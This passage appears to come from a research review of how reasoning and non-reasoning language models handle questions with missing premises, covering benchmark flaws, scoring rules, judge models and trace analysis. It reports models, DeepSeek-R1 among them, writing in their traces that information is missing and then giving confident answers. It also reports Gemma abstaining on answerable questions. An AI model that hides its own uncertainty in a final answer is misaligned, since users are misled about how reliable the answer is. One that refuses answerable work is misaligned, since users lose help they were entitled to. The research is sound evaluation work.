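The most common defect is that the altered question still has an answer. Song and colleagues considered o3-mini and GPT-4o as generators, and two of them reviewed 300 random samples from each. They judged 86.93% of o3-mini's altered questions valid and 66.78% of GPT-4o's. Many of GPT-4o's questions were either still answerable or broken in a trivial way. Neither percentage is possible with 300 questions, but 246 out of 283 gives 86.93%, and the test set contains 246 questions. The most likely explanation is that o3-mini left 17 of its 300 questions unaltered and that the 246 valid ones became the test set.

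The reviewers themselves often disagreed. Their Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.519. It compares the observed agreement p_o with the agreement p_e that two people would reach by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

If each reviewer called about 77% of the questions valid, the average of the two generators' rates, then chance agreement (p_e) is 0.64 and observed agreement (p_o) is about 0.83. On that estimate, the two experts disagreed about whether a question was valid in roughly one case out of six, and they settled these cases by discussion. The much larger training set, also written by o3-mini, was not reviewed this way, so about one in eight of its "unanswerable" questions is probably mislabelled.

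One of the examples that Song and colleagues print may be answerable. The original question asks for the angle between the hands of a clock at 2:15. The altered version states that the hands form an angle and then asks, "What is the previous angle?" A reader could take "previous" to mean the angle just mentioned and answer 22.5 degrees.

Removing context has the same problem when the question can be answered without it. Kirichenko and colleagues left a version of Natural Questions, a collection of web searches, out of AbstentionBench because many of the searches could be answered without the accompanying passage. The maths and science questions they took from MMLU and GPQA have a different weakness, which is that they are multiple-choice, so a model has a list of definite answers to pick from even with no context.

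A harder case is a question with no strict answer but a conventional reading that a helpful person would adopt. Every word problem leaves something unsaid. James's problem doesn't state that all his sprints are the same length, and nobody calls this a missing premise. Fan and colleagues excluded letters that stand for well-known constants from their formulas, but one formula is ((γ)) + Ξ, and mathematicians often use γ for the Euler–Mascheroni constant, about 0.577. Gemini 1.5's response noted this and abstained partly because Ξ has no standard value. If the program had used a number instead of Ξ, adding 0.577 to that number would have given a reasonable answer, but the test would have marked it wrong.

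The complete version of a question can be defective too. In Song and colleagues' example of deleted information, the original question asks for an appropriate number of words for a speech that must last 30 to 45 minutes at 150 words per minute. Anything from 4,500 to 6,750 words is appropriate, so the question has no single answer even before information is deleted.

*ReverseMath* (2026) describes an automatic way to catch such cases. Its system generates problems by hiding a known value and asking for it. A language model then tries to solve each problem and must return a number, report that there is no unique answer, or report that the text reveals the hidden value. The system keeps the problem only if the model returns a number that matches the hidden value. A test designer could run the same check on the complete question in each pair.

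Automatic checks are less reliable for the broken half of the test. In *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, the model that verifies each mathematics problem receives the planned contradiction along with the text. This makes the flaw easier to confirm, but it may also lead the model to accept a flaw that isn't there. The researchers also checked the final test set by hand.

### Refuse, ask or assume

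Researchers disagree about what a model should do even when a question is clearly unanswerable. Song and colleagues wanted a refusal, so they added an instruction to every question telling the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer, and counted only that exact phrase. This is easy to check, but a model that explains exactly which fact is missing without using the phrase scores zero.

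Li and colleagues wanted the model to ask for the missing fact, the response that Tong and colleagues also rank highest. Asking requires more skill than refusing. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026), models given logic puzzles with missing information mistook them for complete ones less than 1% of the time, but struggled to judge how much was missing and to identify which facts they needed. A scoring rule that accepts "there is not enough information" can therefore overstate the model's usefulness to someone who wants the problem solved. Son and colleagues give credit only if the model diagnoses the flaw.

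Tsvilodub and colleagues argue that a model should abstain only in critical cases, because real requests are frequently vague. Whether a model should assume a missing premise depends on how obvious the default is and how much harm a wrong guess would do. Assuming that James's sprints are all the same length is harmless and almost certainly right, but assuming a dog's weight to calculate a steroid dose could be wrong and cause harm.

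Kirichenko and colleagues define abstention broadly to include expressions of uncertainty, caveats and partial answers. Fan and colleagues count a response as abstention only if it identifies the missing premise and then declines to answer or requests more information. For the formulas and the swapped questions, they explicitly instruct the judge to treat a formula with variables as a definite answer.

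Asked about Kyle's book, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that Kyle "likely" bought it at a discount, called 25% a common assumption, and gave an original price of $26. Fan and colleagues present this as a failure because the answer never states that the discount is missing. Under the AbstentionBench rule, a judge could instead accept "likely" and "common assumption" as caveats and count the answer as an abstention.

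The next table applies four of the written rules to possible responses to James's problem. "Probably" and "unclear" mark cases that a rule's wording leaves open.

| Response | Fan and colleagues | Kirichenko and colleagues | Song and colleagues | Son and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 540 metres | No credit | No credit | No credit | No credit |
| 540 metres, assuming 60-metre sprints | No credit | Probably credit | No credit | Probably no credit |
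| I don't know | Unclear | Credit | Credit | No credit |
| The length of a sprint is missing | Credit | Credit | No credit | Credit |
| 9d metres, if a sprint is d metres | No credit | Probably credit | No credit | Unclear |
| How long is a sprint? | Credit | Credit | No credit | Probably credit |

The rules agree only on the first row. Abstention rates from different tests are therefore not comparable, even for the same model.

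### The judge model

A program can easily detect an exact phrase, but the broader definitions require reading every response. Researchers usually have another language model, called a judge, do this. Fan and colleagues used GPT-4o and showed it only the last two paragraphs of each response, so it could miss an earlier caveat.

Kirichenko and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as the judge. They labelled 300 responses by hand, refined the judge on half of them and tested it on the other half, where it agreed with the human labels 88% of the time. It identified 83% of the real abstentions, and 86% of the responses it labelled as abstentions were actual abstentions. GPT-4o was barely more accurate, at 89%, and missed more abstentions, so they chose the smaller and cheaper model.

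Even at 88% accuracy, the judge's errors distort the scores. The three figures together imply that the judge also mistook about 9% of definite answers for abstentions. A model that abstained on 80% of unanswerable questions would then score about 68%, and one that abstained on 20% would score about 24%, so a real difference of 60 points would look like about 45.

The check also left out reasoning models and the mathematical datasets, the cases that matter most for studying reasoning models. Its 300 responses came from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B on the general-knowledge datasets. The judge's prompt also includes the label for whether the model should have abstained, with a warning that the label may be wrong. A judge that relies on this label will credit models with abstentions they did not make.

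### Why each broken question needs a twin

A model that replies "I don't know" to everything gets a perfect abstention rate, so a test also needs questions that have answers. Fan and colleagues report accuracy on the complete versions of their questions for this reason. Kirichenko and colleagues also calculate precision, the share of a model's abstentions that were appropriate. If half of the questions are answerable, a model that always abstains has a precision of 50%. Most of the models in their tests rarely abstained when they should have answered.

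Any set of answerable questions would catch a model that refuses everything, but an answerable twin also has almost the same text as the broken question. If the broken questions were longer or harder than the answerable ones, a model could appear to detect missing facts when it was reacting to length or difficulty. Li and colleagues use twins to distinguish failing to see what is missing from being unable to do the mathematics. They restore the missing value, check whether the model can solve the complete problem, and examine its choice of clarifying question only on the problems it can solve.

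### A small paired test

Someone who wants to test a model on missing premises can do it with about a hundred pairs of questions.

1. Write 120 or so word problems that have one answer each. New ones are better than published ones, because a model that saw the original in training might supply the missing number from memory. For example: "A library lends 45 books on each weekday and 80 on Saturday. It is closed on Sunday. How many books does it lend in a week?" The answer is 5 × 45 + 80 = 305. Have two people solve every problem separately, and drop any on which they differ.

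2. Remove one needed fact from a copy of each problem and write down what it was. Deleting "and 80 on Saturday" is a mistake, because a reader may assume that the library lends nothing on Saturday and answer 225. It is better to change the first sentence to "A library lends the same number of books on each weekday and 80 on Saturday." The answer is now 5n + 80, and no value of n is an obvious default.

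3. Mix the complete and broken questions and give them to two people who have not seen the originals, without showing anyone both halves of a pair. Ask whether each question has an answer. Discard the pair if either person finds a reasonable answer to the broken half. Suppose that 100 pairs survive.

4. Put each of the 200 questions to the model in a new conversation, with the same instructions and no hint that information may be missing. Record the answer and the number of tokens.

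5. Sort the responses to the broken questions into definite answers, answers with a stated assumption, bare refusals, and responses that name or ask for the missing fact. Keeping these apart lets readers apply whichever definition of abstention they prefer. Mark the responses to the complete questions as correct, wrong or abstaining.

6. If a judge model does the sorting, label about 100 responses by hand first, taken from the same models as the test, and report how often the judge agrees.

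7. Count a pair as passed only if the model solves the complete question and abstains on the broken one. A model that always refuses passes no pairs, and neither does one that always gives a number. A model that solves 95 complete questions and abstains on 60 broken ones passes between 55 and 60. With 100 pairs the margin of error at that level is about ten points either way, so the test can distinguish a model that passes 60 pairs from one that passes 30, but not from one that passes 55.

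## How reasoning and non-reasoning models compare on missing premises

The difference in response length between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o on missing-premise questions also appears between other reasoning and non-reasoning models, though studies disagree about its size. Many reasoning models abstain less often than non-reasoning ones, but there are exceptions, and a fair test has to compare each reasoning model with a non-reasoning version of the same model.

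### Twelve models on the same broken questions

In an early comparison published in April 2025, Fan and colleagues tested seven reasoning and five non-reasoning models on their four sets of broken questions and on the complete versions of the GSM8K and competition problems. They used no system prompt, so the models had no warning that information might be missing. The token counts include both the trace and the final answer.

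The table shows the average response length on GSM8K questions and the abstention rates on the broken GSM8K and competition questions for eleven of the models.

| Model | Type | Tokens, complete GSM8K | Tokens, number removed | Abstention, GSM8K | Abstention, competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Non-reasoning | 246 | 219 | 44.0% | 15.4% |
| GPT-4o | Non-reasoning | 212 | 202 | 46.9% | 15.4% |
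| Gemini 1.5 | Non-reasoning | 156 | 103 | 54.5% | 5.8% |
| Gemma-2-27B | Non-reasoning | 148 | 131 | 53.8% | 38.5% |
| Phi-3-medium | Non-reasoning | 216 | 210 | 47.8% | 23.1% |
| o1 | Reasoning | 348 | 838 | 55.7% | 30.8% |
| o1-mini | Reasoning | 449 | 762 | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| o3-mini | Reasoning | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% | 11.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Reasoning | 519 | 2,302 | 24.6% | 5.8% |
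| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% | 3.8% |
| S1.1-32B | Reasoning | 1,896 (doubtful) | 5,024 | 16.0% | 15.4% |

All five non-reasoning models wrote slightly less when a number was missing, while all the reasoning models wrote more. Among the reasoning models, response length ranged from 1.7 times the usual length for o1-mini to 4.4 times for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Fan and colleagues summarise the range as two to four times, which is roughly right for the other reasoning models.

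The competition problems show the same pattern with more variation. DeepSeek-R1 wrote 3,200 tokens on the complete problems and 7,268 on the incomplete ones, while o1 wrote 2,502 and 4,189. The increase for o1-mini was only 15%. Among the non-reasoning models, GPT-4o wrote about the same amount either way, while Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and Phi-3-medium wrote less than half as much on the incomplete problems.

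The "doubtful" entry in the table is probably a copying error. Fan and colleagues list the same average lengths on complete questions for S1.1 and the twelfth model, Alibaba's QwQ-32B, with 1,896 tokens on GSM8K and 5,037 on the competition problems. Two different models are unlikely to match to the token on both tests, and their average step counts on complete GSM8K questions differ, at 29 for S1.1 and 39 for QwQ. Fan and colleagues also write that QwQ needed about 1,800 tokens on these questions, which suggests that the numbers are QwQ's and that S1.1's real lengths are missing. On the broken GSM8K questions the two models have different averages, 5,024 tokens for S1.1 and 4,780 for QwQ, so the error seems to affect only the complete ones.

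Some of the extra length in the open models may come from greedy decoding, the setting the researchers used for them, in which the model always chooses the most likely next token. This can trap a model in a loop of repeated text, and a model with nothing to solve may be especially prone to it. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B averaged 12,911 tokens on the undefined-letter formulas, which are at most a line long. Greedy decoding cannot be the whole explanation, because the OpenAI models ran on their default settings and also wrote much more when a number was missing.

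### The exceptions to the headline claim

Fan and colleagues argue from these results that non-reasoning models handle missing premises much better than reasoning models, and that this contradicts the test-time scaling law, the observation that models do better when they spend more tokens on a question. On GSM8K, the non-reasoning models outperformed the open reasoning models and o3-mini. DeepSeek-R1, S1.1, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and o3-mini abstained on 16% to 25% of the questions with missing premises, while the non-reasoning models abstained on 44% to 55%.

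The pattern doesn't hold for o1, which had the highest abstention rate on this set, 55.7%. Its lead over Gemini 1.5 is about one point and could easily be chance. Its lead over GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model also made by OpenAI, is nearly nine points on 582 questions. That is about three times the standard error, so the difference is probably real. o1 also wrote 2.4 times as much on incomplete questions as on complete ones. A model can therefore waste tokens on a long trace and still abstain correctly instead of inventing an answer.

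OpenAI's three reasoning models also differ a great deal from one another. OpenAI published o3-mini's system card a month after o1's, yet o3-mini abstained less than half as often as o1. The gap between the two companies' models is even larger, with o1 abstaining more than three times as often as DeepSeek-R1. This gap suggests that abstention depends heavily on each developer's training choices, beyond the decision to train a model to reason.

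On the competition problems, the non-reasoning models mostly lose their advantage. Their abstention rates run from 5.8% to 38.5%, compared with 3.8% to 30.8% for the reasoning models in the table. GPT-4o abstained on 15.4%, the same as S1.1, while o1 and o1-mini abstained more often than four of the five non-reasoning models. Only about 52 questions were scored, so the gap between o1 and GPT-4o is eight questions, and the gap between DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 1.5 is one.

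Gemma-2-27B has the best abstention rate on the competition problems, but it also abstained on 11.5% of the complete versions, about 6 questions out of 52, compared with 20 of the broken ones. Some of its correct abstentions may therefore reflect a general reluctance to answer hard problems. Fan and colleagues say that the harder broken questions require reasoning ability, which fits the example of the 360 students.

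The two sets with obvious flaws give opposite results. On the word problems with the wrong question attached, ten of the twelve models abstained at least 84% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 abstained on 84.3% but averaged 1,996 tokens, about sixteen times as many as GPT-4o, which abstained on 96.3%. On the formulas, DeepSeek-R1 abstained on 6% and QwQ on none, while o1 and o3-mini abstained on 78% and 76%, more than every non-reasoning model except Gemma. Gemini 1.5, a non-reasoning model, abstained on only 20%. The formula results are harder to interpret because a model that restated or simplified the formula would fail under the judge's rule about variables.

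These results support a narrower claim than the paper's. Reasoning models reliably write more when a premise is missing, and the open reasoning models of early 2025, though not OpenAI's o1, were much worse than non-reasoning models at declining to answer simple questions.

### A model and its own non-reasoning version

If DeepSeek-R1 does worse than GPT-4o on missing-premise questions, reasoning training may not be the cause, because the two models differ in many other ways. For example, if OpenAI rewarded GPT-4o for asking clarifying questions, that alone could make it abstain more often than DeepSeek-R1. Comparing a reasoning model with a non-reasoning model built on the same base removes most of these differences.

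Fan and colleagues' table allows a comparison of three models built on Qwen2.5-32B, though they don't present their results this way. S1.1-32B is Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with further training on reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B is a Qwen2.5-32B model that DeepSeek trained on DeepSeek-R1's responses. The table below shows how often each of the three abstained on questions with missing premises.

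| Broken questions | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | S1.1-32B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula with an undefined letter | 44.0% | 18.0% | 42.0% |
| Wrong question attached | 98.3% | 57.0% | 88.3% |
| GSM8K, number removed | 44.0% | 16.0% | 24.6% |
| Competition, premise removed | 15.4% | 15.4% | 5.8% |

Neither reasoning version did better than the non-reasoning one on any set. S1.1 scored 26 to 41 points lower on three of them, and the distilled model scored 2 to 19 points lower. Both dropped sharply on GSM8K. They wrote 5,024 and 2,302 tokens per GSM8K question with a missing premise, compared with 219 for the non-reasoning model. This is better evidence against reasoning training than the comparison of all twelve models, although it covers only one original model.

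In June 2025, Kirichenko and colleagues compared S1.1 with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B with Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, on the 20 datasets of AbstentionBench. Each reasoning model could use up to about 4,000 tokens for its trace. The researchers then forced it to begin a final answer, and the judge saw only that answer.

Reasoning training lowered abstention by an average of 24%, which could mean percentage points or a share of the original rate. A model that had abstained on 60% of the unanswerable questions would drop to 36% on the first reading and to about 46% on the second. The reasoning versions abstained less even on the mathematics and science questions, where their training should help most. The training had otherwise worked as intended, since S1.1 gave more correct answers than Qwen2.5 on the answerable questions in these subjects.

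The reasoning models in both pairs learned from examples of written reasoning, and neither went through the large-scale reinforcement learning that produced DeepSeek-R1. The drop therefore shows only what happens when a model learns to imitate long reasoning traces. A separate experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues provides evidence on reinforcement learning by following one model through successive stages of training.

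AbstentionBench also gives a different ranking of o1 and GPT-4o. On average, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct abstained more reliably than the other models Kirichenko and colleagues tested, and o1 beat GPT-4o only on some datasets, such as those with false-premise questions. This doesn't contradict o1's lead on word problems with a missing number, because most of AbstentionBench consists of other kinds of unanswerable question, including ones about personal opinion and recent events. Model size made almost no difference, with Llama models of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters abstaining at about the same average rate.

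Ability may matter for some kinds of question, however. On AbstentionBench's version of GSM8K, the models that solved more of the complete problems also tended to abstain on more of the incomplete ones. On questions whose answers had changed since the models' training, the more accurate models abstained less. This may explain why o1's results differ from those of the matched pairs. Mathematical ability may help a model see that a problem is unsolvable, while reasoning training may make it less willing to say so. If so, o1 could have gained more from its ability than it lost through its reasoning training. Nobody outside OpenAI can test this, because the company hasn't released a version of o1 without that training.

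### More time to think

If a missing premise takes work to find, a model should abstain more often when it has more tokens to think. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by interrupting S1.1 after 512, 768, 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens and making it answer. Accuracy on complete questions rose with the limit, as expected from test-time scaling, but abstention on unanswerable questions did not. It stayed about level for the GSM8K version and fell for Unanswerable Math Word Problems, a set of school problems that other researchers had altered so that they have no answer.

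This experiment is stronger evidence than a comparison of different models because only the token limit changes. It also counters the objection that the models failed to abstain only because the researchers cut them off too early. S1.1 often needs more than 4,000 tokens on a question with a missing premise, but if the cutoff were the cause, abstention should have risen with the limit, and it did not.

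A model forced to answer partway through a solution may hedge because it hasn't finished, and AbstentionBench's broad definition could count the hedge as an abstention. That would inflate abstention rates at the lowest reasoning limits and exaggerate the decline as the limits rise, but it would not explain why the longest traces didn't help.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B followed the same trend as S1.1. OpenAI's effort setting for o1 gave mixed results, and Kirichenko and colleagues note that they can't see how that setting works. The finding that more thinking doesn't improve abstention is therefore based on two open models that were trained on written reasoning traces.

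### Six matched pairs

In September 2026, Tsvilodub and colleagues extended the matched comparison to six pairs of open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The pairs are two sizes of Qwen3, plus Olmo, Falcon, Phi-4-mini and Llama, whose reasoning version is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They tested every model on 500 test items from QuestBench, which have missing variables, and 500 from AbstentionBench, using the prompt mentioned earlier that warned information might be missing.

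The researchers analysed the results with Bayesian regressions, which give an estimate and a range that has a 95% probability of containing the true value under the statistical model. Most estimates are on a log-odds scale. An 80% success rate corresponds to odds of 4 to 1, and a 50% rate to odds of 1 to 1. The table converts the estimates to ordinary odds, assuming the coefficients have their usual interpretation.

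| Comparison | Estimate | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models, answering versus abstaining | 0.96 (0.87 to 1.06) | The odds of a right response are about 2.6 times higher on answerable questions |
| Abstaining, people versus reasoning models | 1.03 (0.73 to 1.35) | The odds of abstaining correctly are about 2.8 times higher for people |
| Gap between answering and abstaining, reasoning versus non-reasoning versions | 1.67 (1.54 to 1.80) | The gap is about 5.3 times larger, in odds, for reasoning versions |
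| Length, non-reasoning versions, answerable versus unanswerable | −24 tokens (−759 to 714) | No clear difference in either direction |

Suppose both versions of a model answer equally well, and the non-reasoning version abstains on 80% of the unanswerable questions, which is odds of 4 to 1. The third effect would divide those odds by 5.3, to about 0.75, so the reasoning version would abstain on about 43% of the questions.

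The estimate of 5.3 is harder to interpret because the two models in a real pair do not answer equally well. It measures the gap between two scores, and reasoning training could widen that gap by raising accuracy on answerable questions without lowering abstention. Tsvilodub and colleagues report that the reasoning versions also did worse on the unanswerable questions, so the gap did not come only from better answers. But if any of the gap did come from better answers, 5.3 overstates the damage to abstention.

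In four of the six pairs, the non-reasoning version was better at abstaining than at answering. The prompt may have contributed, since it told the models to look for a reason to abstain. A model that over-applies this instruction will abstain too often, which raises its score on unanswerable questions but lowers its accuracy on answerable ones.

The pairs are also not equally well matched. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* switched thinking on and off within a single Qwen3-32B. If Tsvilodub and colleagues did the same, their Qwen3-32B pair has identical weights, and any difference comes from the mode. Other developers train the two versions separately from a shared base model. Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that reasoning training causes the gap. The direction of the effect supports them, but their experiment can't show whether the harm comes from the training itself or from writing a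 long trace before each answer.

The length results are weaker than the abstention results. The estimate for the non-reasoning versions has a range of more than 700 tokens on either side, so the experiment could have missed a sizeable difference. The evidence that reasoning models write more on unanswerable questions is stronger for the four small models that the researchers later retrained. Before retraining, these models averaged about 20% more tokens on unanswerable questions (1,261) than on answerable ones (1,055).

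### People and the same questions

Tsvilodub and colleagues drew the questions for their timed human study from the same two benchmarks. They recruited 126 native English speakers online, of whom 83 passed every part of an attention check. Each participant saw six of the 24 questions, half mathematics and half common sense. Participants first chose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable", then typed either the answer or an explanation of what was missing. A hint at the top of the screen defined the two choices.

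The participants took 3% longer on the answerable questions than on the unanswerable ones, with a plausible range from 13% less time to 21% more. For mathematics questions alone, they took about 14% longer on the answerable ones. The common-sense questions provide very little evidence about effort, because the plausible range runs from about half as much time to about twice as much and the questions do not come in matched pairs.

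Participants took about 39% longer on hard answerable mathematics questions than on unanswerable ones, but difficulty made no difference to the time they spent on the unanswerable questions. This supports the idea that they stopped searching when they reached the missing information. The times include typing, which might have hidden a difference in thinking time, but the researchers got similar results when they analysed the choice and the typing separately.

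The study paid participants £1.20, plus a bonus of up to 20 pence, for an average of 17 minutes. That rate gave them a reason to hurry through every question, which would make their times more similar. But they took longer on hard questions, and about 13% longer when a question was worth more points, so they were not simply clicking through.

The paper describes the participants as highly accurate, but its formal result for unanswerable questions shows only that they were very probably better than chance. They were more accurate on answerable questions, but the range for that difference is too wide to say by how much. The participants were still better at abstaining than every reasoning model tested. When people did answer an unanswerable question, they often relied on an assumption from their own lives. Asked "Who is the prime minister?", someone might name the prime minister of the country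 they live in. The models were more likely to estimate a missing number, such as a typical number of students on a campus, and then calculate with it.

Models and people are more alike on questions that have answers. According to Tsvilodub and colleagues' summary, *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2025) found that reasoning models tend to use more tokens on problems that take people longer, across a variety of answerable tasks. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' results on competition problems.

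In all the comparisons so far, reasoning models wrote more on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones. If trace length followed human effort everywhere, they would have written about as much on both, and slightly less on unanswerable questions in mathematics. Token counts therefore seem to follow human time only when there is an answer to find. The two studies used different tasks and models, so they don't show exactly where this relationship breaks down.

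Models and people also responded differently when a task was more important. When Tsvilodub and colleagues told the models that a task was very important and asked for detailed reasoning, the small reasoning models wrote about 290 more tokens on unanswerable questions and 160 more on answerable ones. The human study used points rather than instructions to signal importance, and participants' extra effort was not concentrated on the unanswerable questions. This difference in method may partly explain the difference in behaviour.

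### Newer models

In May 2026, Gu and colleagues published abstention rates of 18.6% to 41.4% for what they describe as frontier models, but two of these were not among the strongest models available by then. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small model that DeepSeek distilled from the original R1, had the 18.6% rate. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, an open model from mid-2025, had a rate of 21.1%. The comparison also covers closed models.

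When questions included all the necessary information, the DeepSeek model answered 91.8% correctly and the Qwen model 97.5%. The questions came from Fan and colleagues' sets and four parts of AbstentionBench, including a set of medical questions. Both models sometimes wrote in the trace that information was missing and then gave a definite answer anyway.

The increase in length was much smaller than in the April 2025 results. The table compares how many tokens selected reasoning models used on average for answerable and unanswerable questions in the three studies that report both.

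| Study | Model | Answerable | Unanswerable | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues, GSM8K | o1 | 348 | 838 | 2.4 |
| Fan and colleagues, GSM8K | DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 2.6 |
| Fan and colleagues, GSM8K | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 519 | 2,302 | 4.4 |
| Gu and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 1,687 | 2,606 | 1.5 |
| Gu and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 2,659 | 2,839 | 1.1 |
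| Tsvilodub and colleagues | Average of four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters | 1,055 | 1,261 | 1.2 |

The two distilled Qwen models are a reason for caution about concluding that newer models have partly overcome the problem. DeepSeek made both in the same way and they differ mainly in size, yet the ratio is 4.4 in one study and 1.5 in the other. Test conditions must explain much of that difference. Fan and colleagues' GSM8K comparison uses easy questions and the same questions with a premise removed. Gu and colleagues average over several subjects, including graduate-level science, where even the complete questions need long traces. They also used some randomness in sampling instead of greedy decoding, which makes endless repetition less likely. Tsvilodub and colleagues capped responses at 10,000 tokens and told the models to stop once they detected that information was missing.

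Abstention rates also vary with the test. On the AbstentionBench questions in Tsvilodub and colleagues' study, the small reasoning models abstained on 69% of the unanswerable questions that did not involve opinions or false premises, and on 46% of those that did. These rates are far higher than those Gu and colleagues found, but Tsvilodub and colleagues included a warning in the prompt and used a judge with a broad definition of abstention. Neither study's rates can be generalized to current reasoning models.

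These comparisons provide little evidence about the largest commercial models. Among OpenAI's reasoning models, the newest that Fan and colleagues tested was o3-mini, and Kirichenko and colleagues tested only o1. Tsvilodub and colleagues used open models with at most 32 billion parameters. None of the three studies shows whether the flagship models on sale in late 2026 behave more like o1, which abstained more than GPT-4o on GSM8K, or like o3-mini, which abstained about half as often as GPT-4o. A paired test could answer that, but it could not isolate the effect of reasoning training, since outsiders cannot run a model such as GPT-6 Astra with reasoning turned off.

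## Whether the model notices that something is missing

A reasoning model that gives a definite answer to a question with a missing premise may not have noticed that a fact was missing, or it may have noticed and answered anyway. The abstention rate can't distinguish these two failures because it depends only on the final answer. The trace often shows which one happened, so researchers read traces themselves or have a judge model read them. They can't do this for o1, the model with the highest abstention rate on the broken GSM8K questions, because they can't see its trace.

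How to fix the problem depends on whether the model notices that information is missing. If it doesn't, it has to get better at working out which facts an answer depends on. If it notices and answers anyway, it already has that ability, at least on that question, and has to learn to stop.

### One trace, paragraph by paragraph

Fan and colleagues marked five recurring moves in S1.1's reasoning trace for a missing-premise question. The same moves appear in DeepSeek-R1's trace for a question about the original price of a book that Kyle bought for $19.50.

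| Move | Example from DeepSeek-R1's trace |
|---|---|
| Rereading the question | It copies out the question and notes that there is no mention of a sale |
| Recalling knowledge | Shops sometimes sell bestsellers at a standard discount, and US shops add sales tax at checkout |
| Assuming | The standard discount might be 25% |
| Doubting | Without a discount rate, nobody could determine the original price |
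| Pausing to check | "Wait", "hold on", "let me check the problem statement again" |

In the first paragraph of its reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 suggests that the book was on sale. It notices the gap in the second, where it writes that the question gives no discount and raises the problem of calculating the price without one. By the fourth, it has written that the original price is "impossible to determine" without further information, which would have been a good place to stop.

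In the fifth paragraph DeepSeek-R1 suggests a discount of 25% and immediately objects that the question doesn't specify one. It then considers whether an earlier question in a set gave the discount, or whether this is a trick question. It rereads the question and sets up an equation, but again has no rate to put in. Fan and colleagues omit the next 24 paragraphs. Near the end the model considers sales tax in different countries, calls the problem "really confusing", and settles on $26, noting that this rests on an assumption.

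The trace has 39 paragraphs. DeepSeek-R1 recognised the gap by the fourth and proposed the 25% discount it finally used by the fifth. The later paragraphs that were published contain no further evidence for 25%. The final answer does not repeat that the price was impossible to determine.

A trace looks very different when the model never notices that something is missing. Gu and colleagues give a multiple-choice question that asks for the probability that all three distances between "the points" are less than the radius of "the circle". The question doesn't specify how to choose the points, or whether to measure distance in a straight line or along the circle. The reasoning model assumed the usual competition set-up, fixed the radius, and began calculating with straight-line distances.

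The researchers also measured the model's uncertainty about each next token. It was low for most of the response, including many of the tokens where the model relied on its own assumptions. They suggest that the model had seen similar problems in training and filled in the missing conditions from habit. This is plausible, but one example doesn't show how often models overlook missing conditions for this reason.

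### Repeated words and repeated paragraphs

Reading traces one at a time is slow, so Fan and colleagues counted words associated with the five moves in responses to GSM8K questions. The table gives the average count per response, first for the complete question and then for the question with a number removed. In the table, a paragraph is any text between blank lines.

| Model | "wait" | "perhaps", "maybe", "might" | "alternatively" | "check" | Paragraphs |
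|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.5 → 14.4 | 4.3 → 44.7 | 1.7 → 16.9 | 2.5 → 3.8 | 21.2 → 54.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.4 → 19.7 | 0.4 → 38.4 | 0.1 → 11.5 | 0.2 → 1.0 | 12.7 → 54.9 |
| S1.1-32B | 6.0 → 21.9 | 7.8 → 84.8 | 4.0 → 42.0 | 3.0 → 5.5 | 29.0 → 79.9 |
| QwQ-32B | 6.4 → 19.4 | 12.4 → 94.1 | 6.7 → 47.0 | 3.4 → 5.0 | 39.2 → 97.9 |
| GPT-4o | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 6.2 → 4.7 |

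Longer responses contain more of every word, so length explains part of the increase. DeepSeek-R1 wrote 2.6 times as many tokens when a number was missing. Its total use of "perhaps", "maybe" and "might" rose tenfold, and the rate rose from 3.5 to 13.8 per thousand tokens. Its total use of "check" rose by only half, so the rate fell from 2.0 to 1.2. By this crude measure, DeepSeek-R1 guessed much more often for its length when a number was missing, but did not check its work more often. Its paragraphs stayed at just under 60 tokens each, so the extra length came from writing more paragraphs.

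To find out whether those paragraphs repeat one another, the researchers used a small embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They calculated the cosine similarity of each pair of paragraphs in a response, which is 1 for identical lists and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.50 on questions with a missing number and 0.45 on complete ones. Similarity also varied much less from pair to pair when a number was missing, with a variance of 0.0008 compared with 0.0079.

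Fan and colleagues interpret this as considerable redundancy, but a difference of 0.05 in similarity is small. They measured it only for S1.1, in responses of more than 50 paragraphs. S1.1 averaged 29 paragraphs on complete questions, so the comparison group consists of unusually long responses, in which the model may already have been struggling. There were probably fewer of these to average over, which could by itself make their similarity scores more variable. The word counts are better evidence of repetition, as are traces like the one about Kyle's book, where the model keeps returning to the missing discount.

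### Doubt in almost every trace

Fan and colleagues also measured how often a model's responses express doubt that a question has an answer. They gave GPT-4o one paragraph of a response at a time and asked whether it suggested that the answer might depend on an unspecified condition. They stopped at the first "yes" and recorded that paragraph's position. The judgements were unstable, so they repeated the process three times and combined the results.

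On GSM8K questions with a missing number, GPT-4o found doubt in

- 83.3% of responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, starting on average at paragraph 3.9;
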